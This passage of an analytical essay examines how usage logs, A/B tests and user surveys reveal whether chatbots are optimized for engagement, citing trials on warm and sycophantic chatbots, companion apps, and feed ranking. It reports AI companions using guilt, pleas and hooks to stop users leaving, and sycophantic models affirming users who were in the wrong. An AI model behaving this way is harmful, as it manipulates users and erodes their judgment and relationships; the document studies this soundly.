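Suppose a user spends two minutes asking an agent to find a plumber, and the agent works on it for three hours overnight. The developer could record this as two minutes of use or three hours. If it counts the agent's activity, the record will show heavy use at night, when the user was asleep. If the agent also checks the user's email every morning, the account could be active every day for a month without the user thinking about it, and a retention rate based on account activity would be close to 100%.

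Low use by the person is just as ambiguous. Someone who hasn't opened the app for three weeks may have an agent that pays the bills and reorders groceries without any trouble, or may have forgotten that they are paying for the service. This is the same problem as good abandonment, but over weeks instead of seconds.

Moreishness, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, should matter less with agents, since the user may have no session to prolong on impulse. But a developer can still select for engagement by keeping the version of an agent that brings people back to the app most often, and that version might do so by asking for approval of decisions it could safely have made alone. A log would record more visits, but an analyst could not tell from the visits alone whether the agent was interrupting too much or being properly cautious about spending someone's money.

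For agents, records of how often people undo the agent's actions, correct it, or give it a similar task again would be more useful than minutes of use. These records can still be explained in more than one way. Someone who never undoes a purchase may be satisfied with it or may not have noticed it.

### Weak evidence and no evidence

Usage data can still be evidence of whether a developer selected for engagement. Retention cannot settle the question, because the same retention could occur either way. But if that retention is more likely in one case than in the other, it should shift an observer's opinion.

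Invented numbers show how large the shift might be. Suppose that 80% of chatbots selected for engagement have high retention, and that 70% of other chatbots do too, because useful products also keep their users. With 100 chatbots of each kind, 150 would have high retention, and 80 of those, or about 53%, would have been selected for engagement. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a chatbot was selected for engagement should therefore raise that estimate to about 53% on learning that it has high retention.

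Data on more users of the same chatbot would not raise this figure, because the calculation already assumes that retention is high.

With these numbers, a defender and a critic of OpenAI could both reason correctly from the same retention rate and still disagree almost as much as before. If the defender had thought there was a 10% chance that the company selected for engagement, they would move to 11%. If the critic had started at 90%, they would move to 91%.

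More detailed signals could give stronger evidence. Suppose longer sessions combined with falling user numbers occur in 30% of chatbots selected for engagement and 10% of the others. An observer who starts with a 50% probability that a chatbot was selected for engagement should raise it to 75% if the pattern is present and lower it to about 44% if it is absent.

Several weak signals can also add up to stronger evidence. Ten independent signals, each as weak as the retention rate in the first example, would together raise an observer's confidence that the chatbot was optimized for engagement from 50% to 79%. But signals from one log are rarely independent. People who return often also tend to have more active days and send more messages, so an analyst who treated these as three separate signals would count much of the same evidence three times.

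The real probabilities are unknown. To estimate them, a researcher would need usage data from many chatbots and a reliable account of how each developer chose its models. Chai Research, Meta and Slingshot AI have published this information for some of their chatbots, but all three companies selected those models for engagement. The 0.7 in the first example can only be a guess without a similar group of chatbots whose developers ignored engagement.

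## What comparisons between model variants can show

A usage log records what people did with the chatbot they had, but not what they would have done with a different one. An analyst therefore can't tell from the log how much of their use or any benefit is due to a particular feature. A developer can find out by running an A/B test against a variant without the feature.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 new users to each of two versions of a chatbot. One version ends every reply with an offer of more help, and the other doesn't. Over the next month, the first group uses the chatbot for an average of 60 minutes a week and the second for 50. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have about the same mix of programmers, lonely people and night-shift nurses. Apart from sampling error, the ten-minute difference is the effect of the offers.

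That doesn't show whether the extra minutes helped anyone, since better content and content that just leaves people wanting more can lengthen sessions equally. The developer also has to measure how people in both groups are doing after a month, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. If the offers had annoyed 200 people into leaving, a survey of current users would compare a group that had lost its least satisfied members with one that hadn't.

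| Effect of the feature on use | Effect on benefit | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The feature helps people, and using the chatbot more may be part of how it helps |
| Up | Flat or down | The feature holds people without doing them any good that the developer measured |
| Down | Up | The feature lets people finish sooner or stop when they want to |

Even if use and benefit both rise, some of the extra minutes may be worthless, because a feature can improve the answers and also make the chatbot harder to leave. A developer can also fail to detect a real benefit. A questionnaire about mood would miss an improvement in a user's Spanish, and a small trial could miss any modest improvement. OpenAI's example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment belongs in the last row, and a developer that kept only changes that raised use would discard that agent.

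### Five versions of one model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They describe a relationship-seeking chatbot as one that jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in the user's life.

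The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when it is added to the numbers at one layer. They tested five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. The version at −1 was the coldest and the version at 1 was the warmest.

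Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but a user can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model.

The researchers ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

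This table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. Points are on scales from 0 to 100. Health scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 points |
| How much they liked it | +5.4 points |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
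| Separation distress: sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (no clear difference) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

Four weeks of warmth had no detectable average effect on emotional health. The margin of error is about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average effect was very small. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect shrank over the month.

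The advantage in engagingness also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. A developer that tested the versions for only one day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's relationship-seeking was set to a moderate 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot would be at 0.28. The most appealing version was therefore not far from the models people already had.

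The schedule determined how often participants talked to the chatbot. The researchers paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks. Of those who started, 91% reached the final session, and dropout rates were similar across groups. A log of active days would have looked much the same for every version, yet people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when the conversations ended and wanted more AI companionship.

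But the researchers imposed that similarity, so the trial can't show what people would have done if left to themselves. They might have visited a warm chatbot twice as often, or tired of it within two weeks. Their stated intentions suggest that some would have sought more, but people don't always do what they say in a survey.

Varying only one trait is also hard. In the researchers' tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as they moved the setting from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants saw. Some of the effects attributed to "warmth" may therefore come from flattery.

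### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. If that happened with a chatbot, return visits would be a poor sign of satisfaction.

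The researchers measured liking after every conversation, using ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting every week, using separation distress. They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

OpenAI's inference from return visits looks weakest for the 23.0% of all participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That share includes people who had the cold versions, so it isn't the effect of warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimated that effect by comparing the groups. They found one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version, or about 4 percentage points. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking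 version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one in 11, or about 9 points.

The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, which is fair as long as a signal isn't taken as proof. They classified people by the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone who came to dread the conversations. Separation distress also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something harmless.

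One test measured behavior instead of ratings. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately, and saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the rest. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting, but they were not clearly more common with the warm versions as a group than with the cold ones. This result supports the effect of warmth less strongly than the questionnaires did.

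Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a three-week trial, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and differed in whether they affirmed people's views. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

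Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic version felt better understood by it and found the conversations more helpful. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic version as the one they would most want to keep talking to.

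Together these results loosely resemble the second row of the earlier table, with higher demand and slightly lower benefit. People chose a chatbot after short conversations, while the researchers tracked social satisfaction in a different group over a month of use, and the difference of 0.19 points is small. But demand and benefit still moved in opposite directions, which they shouldn't if people reliably prefer the version that is better for them.

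### Minutes of ChatGPT use

Participants could vary their time with the chatbot a little more in the trial that ran alongside OpenAI's study of emotional use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

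| Randomly assigned condition | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Non-personal topics | 4.92 |
| Personal topics | 5.12 |
| Open-ended conversation | 6.02 |

The assignment caused these differences. The engaging voice increased time spent by about 40% over text, though part of the increase may be because conversations take longer aloud. Most people also stayed close to the five minutes the researchers had asked for, so even this comparison shows little about how long people use a chatbot when nobody suggests a time.

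The trial's best-known finding, by contrast, is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to spend more time, so the correlation can't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier because of the breakup.

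After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. Random assignment makes that comparison much stronger than the correlation with time, but the adjustment weakens it, because the voices changed how long people talked. If a voice draws lonely people into longer conversations, the adjustment would compare groups that are no longer alike. Among participants who averaged ten minutes a day, the text group would consist of people who like long chats anyway, while the voice group would also include lonely people who would otherwise have stopped at five.

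Adjusting for time spent also removes any effect voice has by changing how long people use the chatbot. If voice made each minute less isolating but added enough minutes to cancel the gain, the adjusted figure would show only the gain. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of time spent, would show the overall effect. The finding that voice loses its advantages among heavy users has the same weakness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

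Still, the engaging voice raised use the most and had the lowest adjusted dependence score of the three, which counts against the assumption that a more engaging chatbot must create more dependence.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye before leaving a chatbot, which lets researchers see what happens when someone apparently wants to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% of conversations with the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of those with the older chatbot Cleverbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

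"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" reports a test of six companion apps. On each app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. This was repeated 200 times per app, and the researchers classified the replies by hand. Across PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, were manipulative.

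The audit shows that the tactics are common but doesn't show whether they work. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes, then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

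| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
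| Hint that it has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times in messages after the goodbye, comes from the last row. The ratio is large, but the baseline was tiny, and the extra time averaged less than two minutes.

The experiment is useful because the researchers also asked people how they felt. The hint raised curiosity and the pushier replies provoked anger, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hint did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got a neutral farewell. All the continued conversations would count as engagement in a log, but when De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of them, they found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving.

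The separate experiment suggests that a developer might be able to detect the crude tactics from retention data. People who read the plea or the role-played grab were much more inclined to quit, so a developer that tested those replies over a month might see users leave. The hint kept people longest and had no clear effect on their intention to quit, so a developer that checked both session length and retention might find nothing wrong with it.

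The participants in the experiment were paid and said goodbye because the instructions told them to, and many stayed only to be polite. Real users may brush off such replies, or they may be more susceptible after months with the same companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a 2026 interview study, points toward the second possibility. Users described feeling responsible for a companion's emotional needs and under pressure to stay or come back, and one said hers constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Guilt played no detectable part in the one-off experiment, but it could well matter more in a long relationship. The interviews can't show how many users feel this way.

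### Inserted breaks as a probe

A developer can also add a pause and see which users leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that has little value and hardly any moreishness, and that doesn't reduce the user's interest in further items. In their model, a feed that includes breaks behaves like a feed whose items all have the average qualities of the mixture.

User A and User B both averaged 11 items a session, but A wanted ten of them and B wanted two. Suppose one item in ten, chosen at random, is replaced by a break that has no value, no moreishness and no chance of satisfying the user's interest. User A's session grows to about 12 items, because the breaks count as items, and A's benefit falls from 49 to about 48. User B's session shrinks to fewer than 7 items, and B's benefit rises from 1 to more than 5. An analyst could therefore tell the two users apart by how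 they respond to breaks.

With a real chatbot, some of the people who leave when a break reminder appears would have left then anyway, so the developer needs a randomly chosen group that gets no reminders. If 30% of users leave when a reminder appears at 40 minutes, and 10% of comparable users leave at that point without one, the reminder accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points.

Those 20 points could still include people whom the break interrupted in the middle of something they wanted to do. Even a slow reply makes some people leave. *Worth the Wait?*, a 2026 study, examined reply times in everyday use of a single chatbot, where users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. They were 1.4 percentage points less likely to do so after replies in the second-fastest 10% than after those in the fastest 10%, and 2.2 points less likely after those in the slowest 10%. The effect was less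 consistent for GPT-4-class models than for GPT-3.5. Users who stopped after a wait may have reflected and decided to stop, or may just have lost patience.

People's later behavior can help separate these explanations. Someone who leaves at a reminder and comes back ten minutes later to finish a spreadsheet probably wanted to continue, while someone who stays away until the next day and turns on reminders for every session probably didn't. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for requests like the second person's, because if more people ask for breaks as a platform optimizes for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off in some way.

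Offering breaks is not evidence that a developer puts users ahead of engagement. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) designed an algorithm that schedules breaks to maximize long-term engagement. In their model, good recommendations make people visit more often, but frequent visits use up their interest, which recovers during breaks. They borrowed the equations from ecology, where they describe how predators that eat too many prey end up starving.

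The effect of breaks in these equations can also depend heavily on how use is measured. Suppose that, with nothing to attract people, visits would decline at a quarter of the rate at which recommendations increase them when interest is full. If one visit in five then brings a break instead of content, the long-run number of visits rises by about 15%, while the amount of content people consume falls by about 8%. A developer could accurately describe this change as either less use or more engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated behavior built from two real datasets, so they showed that breaks can raise engagement under these assumptions, but not that ChatGPT's reminders do.

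### Compared with what?

A trial measures the difference between the versions it compares, so the apparent answer can depend on the baseline. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, which looks like mild harm. Compared with people in a separate trial who had only one session, however, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was better off by 0.09 standard deviations, which suggests that the emotional conversations had no effect and the political ones helped. This second comparison is less secure because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

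The same problem limits conclusions about warmth. Warm and cold versions left people in equally good health, but one would expect that result whether both helped, both harmed or neither had any effect. User benefit depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, which a comparison between two chatbots can't measure.

A control group that doesn't use the product can help show how much of a change would have happened anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared students assigned to the Flourish app with a control group, counting everyone assigned to the app however little they used it. After six weeks, the app group reported more positive emotions, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster in the app group. If the researchers had followed only the app's users, they would have credited Flourish with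 the whole decline, including the part that probably came from settling in on campus. Loneliness also fell in the ChatGPT trial, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot and acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the decline.

This kind of baseline has the opposite weakness. It can show that Flourish as a whole helped, but not whether it would have helped more or less if its conversations had been longer or if it had pleaded with people to stay. To find out whether a chatbot helps and which features are responsible, a researcher needs several variants and a group that uses none of them, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

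### Short trials and free use

Novelty can make a change look better or worse at first than it is. The warm chatbot's appeal faded within a month, but people may also need time to appreciate a change. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalized chatbots, found that people's ratings of the chatbot's competence rose from session to session, but just as much without personalization as with it. A developer that had launched personalization and seen ratings rise would have been wrong to credit the feature. Personalization also made no clear difference to whether people regretted what they had shared or decided.

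A month is a short time for a habit to form, and harm that takes a year to appear won't show up in any of these trials. Longer studies usually lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This is worrying, but the users chose whether to keep a companion, and those whose friendships were already failing may have relied on one more. Almost two-thirds of the original group also didn't answer the second survey.

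Trials inside deployed products can let people use a chatbot as they please, which the trial of warm and cold versions did not. In December 2025, the chatbot platform Agnes AI randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas, one warm and empathetic and the other concise and neutral. The 18-day experiment, described in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), changed only the system prompt, not the underlying model. To learn whether users benefited, a platform would also have to follow up with everyone it assigned, including people who tried the chatbot once and never came back. Few companies do this, probably because it is harder than counting messages.

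### An effect is not a motive

Suppose a perfect trial found that one feature doubled use and left people worse off. That would be strong evidence against OpenAI's reading of return visits for a chatbot with that feature. It would not show whether the developer had optimized for engagement, because two firms can launch the same model for different reasons, and any trial of that model would produce the same result for both.

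In the audit of farewells, Chai's replies were manipulative less often than those of the four other apps that gave any manipulative replies, yet Chai Research has published its method of selecting chatbots for conversation length and retention. The rate of manipulative farewells is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard a company has selected for engagement. On an app such as Character.ai, where users create the characters, a companion may beg people to stay because its creator wanted a needy character.

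De Freitas and colleagues treat the contrast with Flourish as support for the idea that a company's aims shape what its app does. The idea is plausible, though one wellness app is weak evidence for it. They also leave open whether the tactics come from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know about them.

Such results can still shift an observer's opinion. A feature that raises use without helping anyone is more likely to survive at a company that selects for engagement than at one that selects for accuracy. The feature's presence is stronger evidence of selection for engagement if the company had tested a version without it and knew the result. But the trials also make it more plausible that a model became warm and flattering because its developer trusted users' ratings. People preferred the warm chatbot most strongly in their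 first session, and a majority picked the sycophantic one after a short conversation.

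## What outcomes that users endorse can show

An endorsed outcome is a result that users say, on reflection, they wanted from using a chatbot. Such outcomes are direct evidence about whether people benefit, which usage logs and extra minutes of use in an A/B test cannot settle. But users' answers depend on what a researcher asks and how long after the chatbot use the researcher asks it.

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister over money and asks a chatbot to help him write to her. Several things might then look like success:

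- He gives the draft a thumbs-up because it is well written.
- He enjoys the conversation because the chatbot takes his side.
- He completes his task by sending the message.
- He scores higher on a mood questionnaire a week later.
- A month later, he says that he had wanted to make peace with his sister and that the message helped.

Only the last is an endorsed outcome. The other four could happen even if the message ended the relationship. People can also endorse a result that lowered their mood, such as learning that their business plan would not work.

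*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that placebo controls, which have no effect, may still make users more satisfied. It also cites research in which users could fail to notice controls that had a large effect.

### Why reflection counts for more

We have good reason to trust what people say later over what they did at the time. They know more by then. For example, the man can't tell how his sister will take the message until she has read it. They can also weigh the conversation against what they lost to it, such as a night's sleep, and they no longer feel the impulse to send one more message. This is roughly why Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones.

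One can object that relying on what users later endorse favors their later judgment over their judgment at the time. Someone who talks to a chatbot until one in the morning may say at noon that they would rather have slept, but by then they aren't lonely, and they had as much at stake when they were lonely at midnight. Reflection also distorts people's answers, because when asked what they want, they often describe what they think they ought to want.

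*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, proposes a way to judge welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices to trust. Under their definition, one option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose someone chooses the chatbot over sleep at midnight, but at noon sets a lock on the app so that they will sleep instead. Neither option is then unambiguously better. But the same person may prefer a direct answer to a padded one at both times, and that judgment holds whether one trusts the midnight choice or the noon choice.

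Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst disregard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. At midnight, the user may believe they will stop after ten minutes, although they have never stopped in less than two hours. The midnight choice then rests on a mistake, so the analyst can give the noon choice more weight without claiming that people choose better when calm. The same rule can discount a judgment made on reflection, such as when the user regrets a conversation because they believe it took three hours, but the log records forty minutes.

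### Surveys after a session

The simplest way to measure this is to ask users at the end of a session whether their time was well spent. Surveys produce far less data than usage logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of product one has. A developer could check whether past changes that raised engagement also raised reported benefit. If they did, the developer has some reason to rely on its usage data.

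Theorem 5.1 of their paper makes a finer comparison, between short and long sessions with the same product. The result depends on whether span (the chance that the user still wants more) or moreishness (the chance of continuing on impulse) is greater. If span is greater, users wanted most of what they got in a long session, and beyond some length the average benefit rises with each extra item. If moreishness is greater, users in a long session continued mostly on impulse, and beyond some length the average benefit falls.

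Users A and B from the earlier example, whose session lengths have the same distribution, show the difference. User A has a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.5, and User B has the reverse. For both, an item is worth 6 while they are interested and costs 1 in time. The paper's formula gives these average benefits for sessions of each length:

| Session length | User A's average benefit | User B's average benefit |
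|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 items | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 5 items | 19.2 | 6.8 |
| 10 items | 42.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 items | 92.5 | −6.5 |

Of the 20 items in a session, User A wanted nearly 19 on average and User B wanted just over two, so one survey question could distinguish these users.

User B's benefit rises a little before it falls, because the first few items are valuable enough to make up for some drift. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a developer who sees this pattern could conclude that its content is both valuable and very moreish, and might help users limit their time. If each item were worth less than twice the time it took, User B's average benefit would fall from the start.

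The theorem assumes that the survey measures benefit, perhaps with some random error. If people who feel they have wasted an evening close the app without answering, long sessions will seem more beneficial than they were. Comparing different people could also mislead. Those with difficult problems may have long sessions and gain a lot, while casual users have short ones and gain little. Reported benefit would then rise with session length even if everyone stayed longer than they wanted to. Comparing short and long sessions by the same person is safer.

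### Wanted time and later regret

A developer can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare their answers with the log. User B wanted 2 items and took 11. By the earlier formula, nine extra items correspond to a moreishness of 0.9.

Researchers sometimes call this unwanted time regretful use. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that minimizing it is not necessarily a good goal, since a product that nobody visits has none. Some drift can be worth accepting, as in the earlier example where better content was also more moreish.

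Regret about the result of a conversation can take much longer to appear. The man who wrote to his sister may be pleased with the message until she replies. A survey a month later would capture his regret, but he might blame the chatbot for a good apology that she was in no mood to accept. He may also remember the quarrel better than the advice. Showing him the original conversation before asking would help him remember the advice, but he might still blame it for his sister's mood.

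### The price of going without

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much money people would accept to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month. They offered each person one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500, and estimated the distribution of valuations from the share who accepted each amount.

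Based on 1,908 responses, the average user in March 2026 would have wanted about $124 for the month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only about $11, up from about $3, so a minority of users accounts for much of the total. Twelve percent refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the average by an estimated 115 million American users to get a total benefit of $172 billion a year. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's online update to the study, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, although individual valuations had fallen slightly since March.

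These figures give OpenAI's reading of return visits some support. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI tools, and regular users' median valuation was about $37 higher than that of infrequent users.

But people who depend on a chatbot would also want more money to give it up. The two writers in the earlier example would ask for the same compensation, although only one had learned from the chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their estimates don't account for effects such as "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise, and that people may answer differently when the choice is hypothetical, as it was here.

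*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, describes a method in which participants' answers determine whether they buy a subscription. Participants talk to four AI assistants and, after each conversation, state the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. If the participant bid at least the cost of providing it, the participant gets access and pays that cost. Otherwise, there is no sale.

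Because the bid doesn't affect the price, people do best by bidding what access is worth to them. If a week of access is worth £5 to someone, they would miss a subscription that costs £3 by bidding £2, and might have to pay £7 if they bid £8. Bids for several versions of a chatbot could show which version people value most. But people would bid just after a conversation, so a flattering assistant might attract a high bid that its user would lower a week later.

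A researcher can also ask what people would pay to have their access limited, as Allcott and colleagues did in the phone experiment.

### A month without a chatbot

Taking a product away from a randomly chosen group shows how people manage without it, while a valuation survey asks them to imagine this. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues only asked participants about going a month without AI, and they suggest that future work check such answers against real choices.

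Researchers could tell the two writers apart by having both actually stop using the chatbot for a while. If the writer who had lost her skill recovered it during the break, she would want less money to stay away at the end than at the beginning, while the other writer would want about the same amount. The break would have to be long enough for habit to fade, because someone might miss the chatbot out of habit for the first week and then stop thinking about it.

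Such an experiment would be hard to enforce. People who lost access to one chatbot could switch to another, and many search engines and customer service lines now include AI. If researchers blocked only ChatGPT, they would learn how much better it is than the next-best option. That difference is a fair measure of ChatGPT's own benefit, but it would understate the benefit of chatbots in general.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

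*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people endorse what an engagement-based system picks for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

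The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wanted more tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted more tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Users endorsed that ranking only slightly more overall, and clearly less for political tweets. A developer that took the extra time as approval would have been roughly right about most tweets but wrong about political ones.

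Milli and colleagues expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad and anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention, and that people should come back to what makes them feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. This weakens the assumption that selecting rankings for retention will remove unpleasant experiences.

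The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by whether each user had said they wanted more like them. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People can endorse a feed that flatters their own group, and someone who thinks they should hear opposing views would not consider such a feed an improvement.

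A chatbot developer could use the same design by showing people two versions' replies to the same message and asking the next day which kind they want more of. This would work best for single replies, because longer conversations with the two versions would soon diverge. Participants in the Twitter study were asked about each tweet individually, which is more deliberate than scrolling, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

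### When people prefer bad advice

Surveys are least reliable when the chatbot has changed the judgment that people use to answer them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed the writer was wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

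Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict based on one of these posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers made the chatbot either critical or about as sycophantic as leading commercial models.

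In all three experiments, people who got the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. After the live conversations, their belief in being right was 25% higher than in the other group, or about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

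In one of the imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the source less when told it was an AI, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. Users' skepticism about a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't influenced them.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism, with no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. Nobody had established who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The evidence of harm is firmer for the imagined conflicts, where readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong. The result about preferences doesn't depend on who was right, since people preferred the version that agreed with them even when most outsiders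 would have told them they were wrong.

### Ratings and regret in Claude conversations

The same conflict between approval and benefit appears in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify them, looking for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

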